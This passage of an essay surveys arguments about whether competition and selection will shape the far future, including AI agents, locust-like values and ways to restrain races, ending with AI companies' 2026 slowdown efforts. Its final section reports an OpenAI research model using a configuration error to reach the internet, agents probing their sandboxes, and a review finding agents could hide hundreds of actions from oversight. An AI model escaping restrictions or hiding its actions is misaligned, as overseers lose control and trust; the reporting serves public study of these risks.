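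This reasoning works best when the competitors are dividing a fixed total. If the AI could credibly threaten to wreck everything, people might give it far more than 1% to prevent that.

If a ruthless rival's winning strategy includes cheating suppliers, altruists who copy it will have to cheat suppliers too, however good their intentions. The assumption is therefore a reason to hope that altruistic values will survive, but not that altruists will behave well while they compete.

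### Patience without kindness

Crawford divides Christiano's 2013 argument into three premises and objects to each. The first is that the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. Crawford replies that altruists who care about the future have strong reasons to hesitate before drastic action. They worry about very large harms, they know their predictions may be wrong, and they suspect their moral views might change with more thought. Someone with only short-term aims may have fewer doubts, and can still change the distant future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

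This objection is strongest if early decisions are hard to reverse. If the main questions stay open for thousands of years, patient people have time to recover from a slow start. But if somebody settles those questions within a few decades, patient people who hesitated could have no influence on the outcome.

The second premise is that the values of people who care about the future are reasonably good. Crawford points out that Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics have also cared about the future. He uses the replicator equation to model how values spread in a population that starts with 1% altruists, who care about the long run, while the rest care only about the short run. If the altruists' rate of spread is 1.5 a year and everyone else's is 1, the altruists make up 60% of the population after ten years. If the altruists' rate is 1.1, Crawford says they reach 5% in seven years, but his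 equation gives about 17 years.

He then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists grow to just over 20% in about eight years, then decline. After about 21 years they are back to 1%, and nearly everyone else is a fanatic.

Crawford does not claim that fanatics will always spread faster. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, but each shrinks in relative terms the rest of the time, at 0.8. Altruists who spread at a steady 1.5 overtake them all, even though at any moment one fanatical group is spreading faster than they are. Fanaticism tends to do well in a crisis, when frightened people want simple answers and a group to belong to, so its long-run success may depend on how often crises happen.

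Altruists may reason more carefully and compromise more easily, which should give them more influence per person. But fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence people who disagree. Crawford thinks we can't tell which advantage is greater.

The third premise is that the future will go well if people with good values have the most influence. Crawford answers that these people might build AI that doesn't share their values, make permanent some values they would later have rejected, or meet hostile aliens. These dangers are real, but none of them involves altruists losing to selfish people. The case of the fanatics damages Christiano's argument more, because selection for patience favours patient fanatics as much as patient altruists.

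It also doesn't rule out patient selfishness. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as other people collect coins. Such a person would have as much reason to save as any altruist. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. This counts against the common assumption that the very rich will run out of selfish things to buy and turn to helping others.

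Patient people might not even have to wait for their savings to grow, because they could trade with impatient ones. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year values £1 million in 200 years' time at about £58 today. An altruist could buy that person's share of the distant future very cheaply, and both would be happy with the trade, but a patient fanatic could do the same.

### Races that everyone would rather avoid

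Carlsmith argues that people who worry about competition often confuse two problems, and he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does too. One is a negative-sum race, in which competition leaves everybody worse off than they could have been. The other is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, in which agents with good values lose because their rivals can do something they can't or won't copy.

The fish farms are in a negative-sum race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described a much larger one among colonists spreading from star to star. He argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Settlers who pause to enjoy a star system fall behind those who quickly turn it into more ships, so the people at the frontier will mostly be descendants of those who hurried.

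Suppose two groups of settlers compete for ten star systems, each containing 100 units of energy. Travelling slowly uses up 10 units per system and travelling fast uses up 40. If both groups go slowly, each gets five systems and has 450 units left. If only one goes fast, it gets nine systems and has 540 units left, while the other gets one system and has 90. If both go fast, each gets five systems but has only 300 units left. Each group does better by going fast whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if both had gone slowly.

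A binding promise to go slowly would solve the problem and leave each group 150 units better off. Carlsmith is optimistic about races like this, because everyone wants the agreement and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

Enforcement may be hardest at the frontier. In an email exchange with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson considered "sooners", colonists who break an agreement by leaving ahead of the others. In his model, the energy needed to catch them rises roughly exponentially with their lead. If catching a ship with a one-year lead took 10 units of energy and each further year doubled that, catching one with a ten-year lead would take 5,120. An agreement would therefore have to stop ships from leaving early, because chasing them would soon take more energy than the star systems were worth.

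Hanson (2008) again considered the edge of a colonisation wave, where settlers contend only with nature and each other. He assumed that by then our descendants would long since have reached the limits of what is physically possible. If so, new technology would no longer interrupt selection before it finished.

But selection also needs many generations, and there may not be many. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model assumes short hops between settlements, and therefore many generations of settlers. The same team had previously calculated that a small fraction of one solar system's resources could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. If most probes flew directly from home, the first senders would choose the probes' values, and selection would have few chances to change them. Competition to launch first might be fierce, but it would happen only once, so it would not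 select for faster settlers over many generations.

Hanson's model also predicts large, quiet regions with vast unused resources, so he did not expect colonists to use up everything. He meant the model to explain why our world seems to be the only inhabited one among so many apparently empty stars.

### Rivals who want the race

Carlsmith calls value systems "locust-like" if they care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants to make paperclips will save some metal for them, so it would rather not waste a galaxy on fuel. A locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because it wants only to burn and expand.

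In the race for ten star systems, a locust that cared only about how many systems it reached would gain nothing by promising to go slowly, because it would get five either way and get them sooner by going fast. Carlsmith concludes that coordination can't solve this problem, but it might work with some locusts. If the altruists offered this locust a sixth system in return for going slowly, the locust would gain a system and the altruists would have 360 units left instead of 300. No offer would work on a locust that valued speed or burning above everything else, or on one that would break its promise.

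Carlsmith admits it is a little unfair to search every possible set of values for one that beats ours, since agents with the winning values, such as pure locusts, might never exist. But he thinks selection could push ordinary agents toward such values. Someone who has come to love money for its own sake can keep investing forever, whereas someone who wants it to build hospitals must eventually stop and build one. Keynes's man who loves only his kittens' kittens is already partway there, because he always puts the future ahead of the present.

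Carlsmith lists other disadvantages that good values might have, and moral constraints are the most familiar. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal even when this means losing to, say, an AI that wants paperclips and is willing to do both. Refusing is a disadvantage only when lying or stealing would help, and among agents who meet repeatedly and can check on each other, it often wouldn't. Carlsmith warns against assuming that this will continue. He points out that the record of liberal societies competing well with dictatorships, which some people find reassuring, covers only about a century, and that nobody has tried most of the possible ways to organise a society.

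Careful thought takes time, which could also be a handicap. Suppose altruists spend ten years deciding what to do with the universe while an equally rich rival doubles its wealth every year. If the altruists invest nothing, the rival will be 1,024 times as rich as they are by the end. They could avoid this by investing first and thinking later, but only for decisions they can postpone. For example, they may not want to release powerful AI until they have thought about what it might do.

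Altruists may also have people to protect. A rival with no humans to look after doesn't have to provide food or breathable air, and can put everything into weapons. But this handicap might shrink as wealth grows. If keeping ten billion people safe takes a fifth of today's economy, it would take 0.02% of an economy a thousand times larger, provided the number of people and the cost per person didn't rise. The handicap would be permanent only if the total cost of protection grew along with the economy.

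Caring about others also gives an enemy something to threaten. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Bob can't copy her strategy, because Alice wouldn't mind if he made the same threat. He could refuse all such demands and hope she stops making them, but if she didn't believe him, animals would suffer. Forethought adds that if suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the good in the future.

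Keeping values intact can also take time and resources. An altruist who makes a million copies of herself may want to check that each still shares her aims, while a rival who doesn't care what his copies value can skip the checks and spread faster. But his original values might not survive in his copies, so skipping the checks is an advantage only for someone who would accept any successor.

### What a world of locusts might keep

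Even if growth-seeking agents won, Carlsmith thinks their world might be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would need to be intelligent, and they would keep learning. An audience member objected that a simple, fast-spreading blight might take over without being intelligent. Carlsmith accepted this possibility, but thought intelligence would matter if the blight had to fight intelligent opponents.

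Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, competition could not remove it without making the mind less capable. If consciousness is a separate feature that uses energy and does nothing useful, competition probably would remove it, as Bostrom feared. If it uses no extra energy, selection would not act on it directly, and it might survive by chance.

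Cooperation is more likely to last, though Carlsmith, like Tomasik, is unsure that it would extend to the weak. Carlsmith is also unimpressed by the argument that whatever works well is beautiful, and offers missiles as a counterexample. A competitive world might at least be varied, like an ecosystem, rather than full of copies of one thing. He suggests that we might feel about it much as we feel about nature today, which has a great deal of both beauty and suffering.

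If competition preserved something good because it was useful, there would probably be less of it than if people valued it for its own sake. Forethought compares someone who loves owning books with someone who only finds it useful to be well read. The second person will have some books, but far fewer. A world that kept just enough joy to motivate its workers would be better than one with no joy, but much worse than one whose owners were trying to produce joy.

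### Whether anyone can stop competing

Christiano's argument works only if the altruist can eventually start spending safely. If she always has to match her rivals, she will postpone the hospitals and happy people she wants forever, and she will behave just like a competitor who only wants to consume and expand. The dispute is therefore about whether a competitor can ever stop competing and keep what she has.

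Suppose altruists and locusts start with equal wealth, and the altruists' wealth falls 0.1% further behind each year because of their scruples. After 1,000 years, the altruists own 27% of everything. If competition ends then and the weaker side can defend itself, the altruists can spend that 27% on whatever they think good. If the stronger side can conquer the weaker, the altruists may end up with nothing. If competition continues for 10,000 years, they own less than 0.005% even without a war.

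Many people tell Carlsmith they are confident that space favours defenders. One commenter on his talk put the chance at perhaps 80%, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by such confidence, since nobody has ever fought a war between stars.

The speed of light limits how far a locust can get ahead. If altruists' probes travel at 99% of light speed, a locust that burns whole galaxies for fuel can go only about 1% faster. If the altruists set off a million years earlier, no locust from the same place can overtake them for the first 100 million years. But if both set off together, even slightly faster locusts will reach every distant galaxy first. Altruists would then need an agreement that reserved some galaxies for them, or the strength to take some from the locusts.

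The same reader raised another possibility, which would undermine both Christiano's argument and the case for defence. Some physicists think that empty space might not be completely stable, and that a disturbance could start a collapse that spread at nearly the speed of light. If an agent with very few resources could trigger one, it could threaten even altruists who owned 99% of the universe. The altruists would have to stop anyone, anywhere, from trying, even if they could defend their own galaxies against an ordinary attack.

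## What could stop or steer this selection, and at what cost?

Altruists who save their wealth for later can spend it only if something eventually stops their rivals from taking it. According to Assadi, three things could do this: a world government that bans harmful ways of competing, an agreement that the main powers trust each other to keep, or defences so strong that people can safely ignore their rivals.

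### Three ways to stop competing

Foragers had none of these when the more numerous farmers began to take their land. Over thousands of years, they had to move away, die out or take up farming, even though farming made people less healthy. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

A few foragers may have had the third safeguard. Until ships improved, farmers probably couldn't reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, and some of the islanders still live by hunting and gathering.

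A world government could end competition between states by force. No state has ever ruled everyone, though groups have tended to get larger throughout history, from bands to cities to empires. Countries could gradually hand over power to bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which at present can only offer help with nuclear energy or withhold it. Or one country could conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and Assadi thinks a similar burst of growth might take a country from 15% to nearly all of it. The government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition would resume with most of the Earth's habitable future still to come.

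Agreements can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules by watching each other.

States find it harder to trust each other. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the land, but the land would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Assadi discusses two possible remedies. Each country could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement, or they could build machines together to enforce it. But each would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to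 write nuclear inspection software that looked honest but accepted fake warheads as real. The winning program did this by changing how much of the data it examined.

Strong defences would make both a world government and an agreement unnecessary. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Nobody knows whether future weapons will also favour defenders.

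If nothing else can prevent an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen, then its probability is at least the probability that all three safeguards are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures of his own. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that states then fail to agree, and a 60% chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. Multiplying these gives a 22% chance that competition continues. This is a minimum if people survive long enough for competition to shape their future, because a world government might still let competition continue. If there were a 10% chance that humanity died out or lost control to AIs first, the figure would fall to 19%.

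Assadi argues that we can dismiss the danger only if we are very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. But moderate confidence in each of the three would do almost as well. If each has a 20% chance of being missing, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three are missing is less than 1%. The real chance may be higher, because the safeguards could fail together. For example, states too suspicious of each other to form a common government may also be too suspicious to keep a treaty.

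### Changing what competition rewards

Ordinary governments can make cheating unprofitable and still leave the grocers competing, so getting Birch to pay its suppliers on time doesn't require anything as drastic as a world government.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent saves its owner £100 each time it cheats a supplier, and suppliers can prove one case in five. If courts only make the owner repay the £100, the owner still gains an average of £80 each time. To remove that gain, courts would have to charge £500 for each proven case. If auditors helped suppliers prove half the cases, £200 would be enough. But audits favour agents that cheat only where auditors don't look. Disclosure does less for suppliers, because shoppers who like low prices can ignore a report that a firm pays late.

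Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control AI reproduction. In Rana and Singh's account of these proposals, regulators would control which AIs make copies and what the copies inherit, and would try to change which traits selection favours. Regulators would treat the add-ons people make for a model, and the altered versions they make of it, as its genetic material.

Rana and Singh reply that regulators first need a way to tell which systems require such controls. They would make developers record the ancestry of every high-impact agent, including its instructions, memories and tools. If a retailer found that one of its sales agents had learned to lie, it could use these records to trace and switch off every agent that had inherited the behaviour. Rana and Singh would also forbid agents from obtaining their own computing power or releasing themselves without supervision, and would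 require tests of whether people can still shut them down in unfamiliar conditions.

They call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers for those they list. A company could meet them all and still copy whichever agent made the most money, as long as a person approved each release. The records also depend on developers being willing to keep them, and someone who downloads a model and alters it at home may not be.

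In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a law that combines several measures of this kind. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies with the most advanced models would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new one, and regulators could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do, and people could still sue for damages. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Hendrycks feared that several generations of AIs could pass in minutes. If AIs began designing their successors, this rule would limit them to four to six generations a year.

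Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because only big companies could afford its fixed costs. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with annual sales of $20 billion, but half at one with sales of $40 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers much of this complaint. But his law would then miss many of the small, downloadable models that worry safety advocates because customising them can remove most of their safeguards.

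### What control could cost

A government strong enough to stop all harmful competition could also do great harm. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide tyranny would be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no better country to compare it with, and its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threaten the regime.

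Protecting against one danger could therefore increase the total risk. Suppose a world government cut the chance of an evolutionary future from 22% to 5%, but had a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The chance of either disaster would rise to about 25%.

To stop locust-like values, which treat growth as an end in itself, from taking over, Carlsmith thinks people might have to ban the creation of agents with those values, or limit reproduction, weapons, new technology and settlement in space. This reminds him of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also warns that people who want more control tend to imagine the best version of it and may get something much worse, such as an incompetent monopoly that keeps everyone else out.

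He is not sure such control is possible, because selection happens at so many levels. A world government would end competition between states, but its officials would still compete for promotion. If the ruthless ones rose fastest, the government could become ruthless even without rivals.

Mistakes could become permanent as well. Assadi suggests that AIs could preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely, because they need not age and people could reset any whose goals had drifted. That would be desirable only if the values were already good. A government with this power in 1700 might have preserved slavery for ever.

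Despite these dangers, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on locust-like values. A listener suggested tolerating every other kind of value. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but said people would first have to check all the other ways bad values might have an advantage.

### When selection is too weak

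Hanson thinks too little competition is also dangerous. He argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that harsh contests have driven most cultural evolution, through war in farming societies and capitalism in industrial ones. People call these contests evil and praise the norms that restrain them, but the contests also remove customs that make a society fail. In his view, nations have increasingly limited capitalism since about 1900, and activists have limited both war and capitalism since the Second World War. Meanwhile, wealth, health and peace have let people follow moral preferences that suited foragers. Customs can then drift until a civilisation no longer works, and groups with many children, such as the Amish, may replace it.

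A useful custom can disappear in this way. Suppose it helps the groups that keep it grow 1% a year faster than other groups. If more than about 1% of those groups abandon it each year and no others adopt it, the custom will die out.

Hanson concludes that a world government created to protect our shared values would be a mistake, because those values are drifting in a harmful direction. He would rather let capitalism run most things, with innovations such as governments run for profit and investors who pay parents to raise profitable children, but he would keep some norms to limit the worst harms.

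He presents this history as plausible but doesn't measure how strong selection was in any period. By "adaptive" he means roughly that a culture can last and spread, so a maladaptive culture might still be pleasant to live in while it lasted. His remedy wouldn't help the village downstream of the tannery, because the tannery has no profit motive to spare outsiders. But his concern about drift is a good reason to prefer audits and liability to a permanent world authority. Firms that face the same audits can still compete in other ways, and if one country's rules do harm, its people can see how other countries manage without them.

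### AI companies try to slow down

When AI companies began to discuss restraint in 2026, they had no world government or binding agreement to rely on. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

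In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If all the companies slow down together, none of them need lose its place, just as the fastest runner in Alchian's race wins even if everyone loafs.

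But Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, and listed competition, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 30 November the heads of OpenAI called for shared limits on how intelligent AI could become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact to keep humans in control. Axios reported that by then there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

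OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed less than a month later, on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, a review by the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its safeguards in live use, but the two groups had not verified this.

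Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls this a substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, what used to be a year's progress would take six months, or a little over seven with a six-week delay.

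Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain much of the rise. The blogger also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it actually starts. He still believes the company postponed something, because it had told investors about a delay in October, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. In this case, liability made a company's promise easier to believe. He was more scornful of Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because he expected at least one never would.

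Amodei also hopes companies will compete to be responsible. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is partner choice, with workers choosing among employers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that recruits may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He adds that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to go faster.

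Amodei and his critics disagree most about how long a slowdown has to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risks very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if China was determined to race. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead, but a delay of several years would use up all of it unless China slowed down too.
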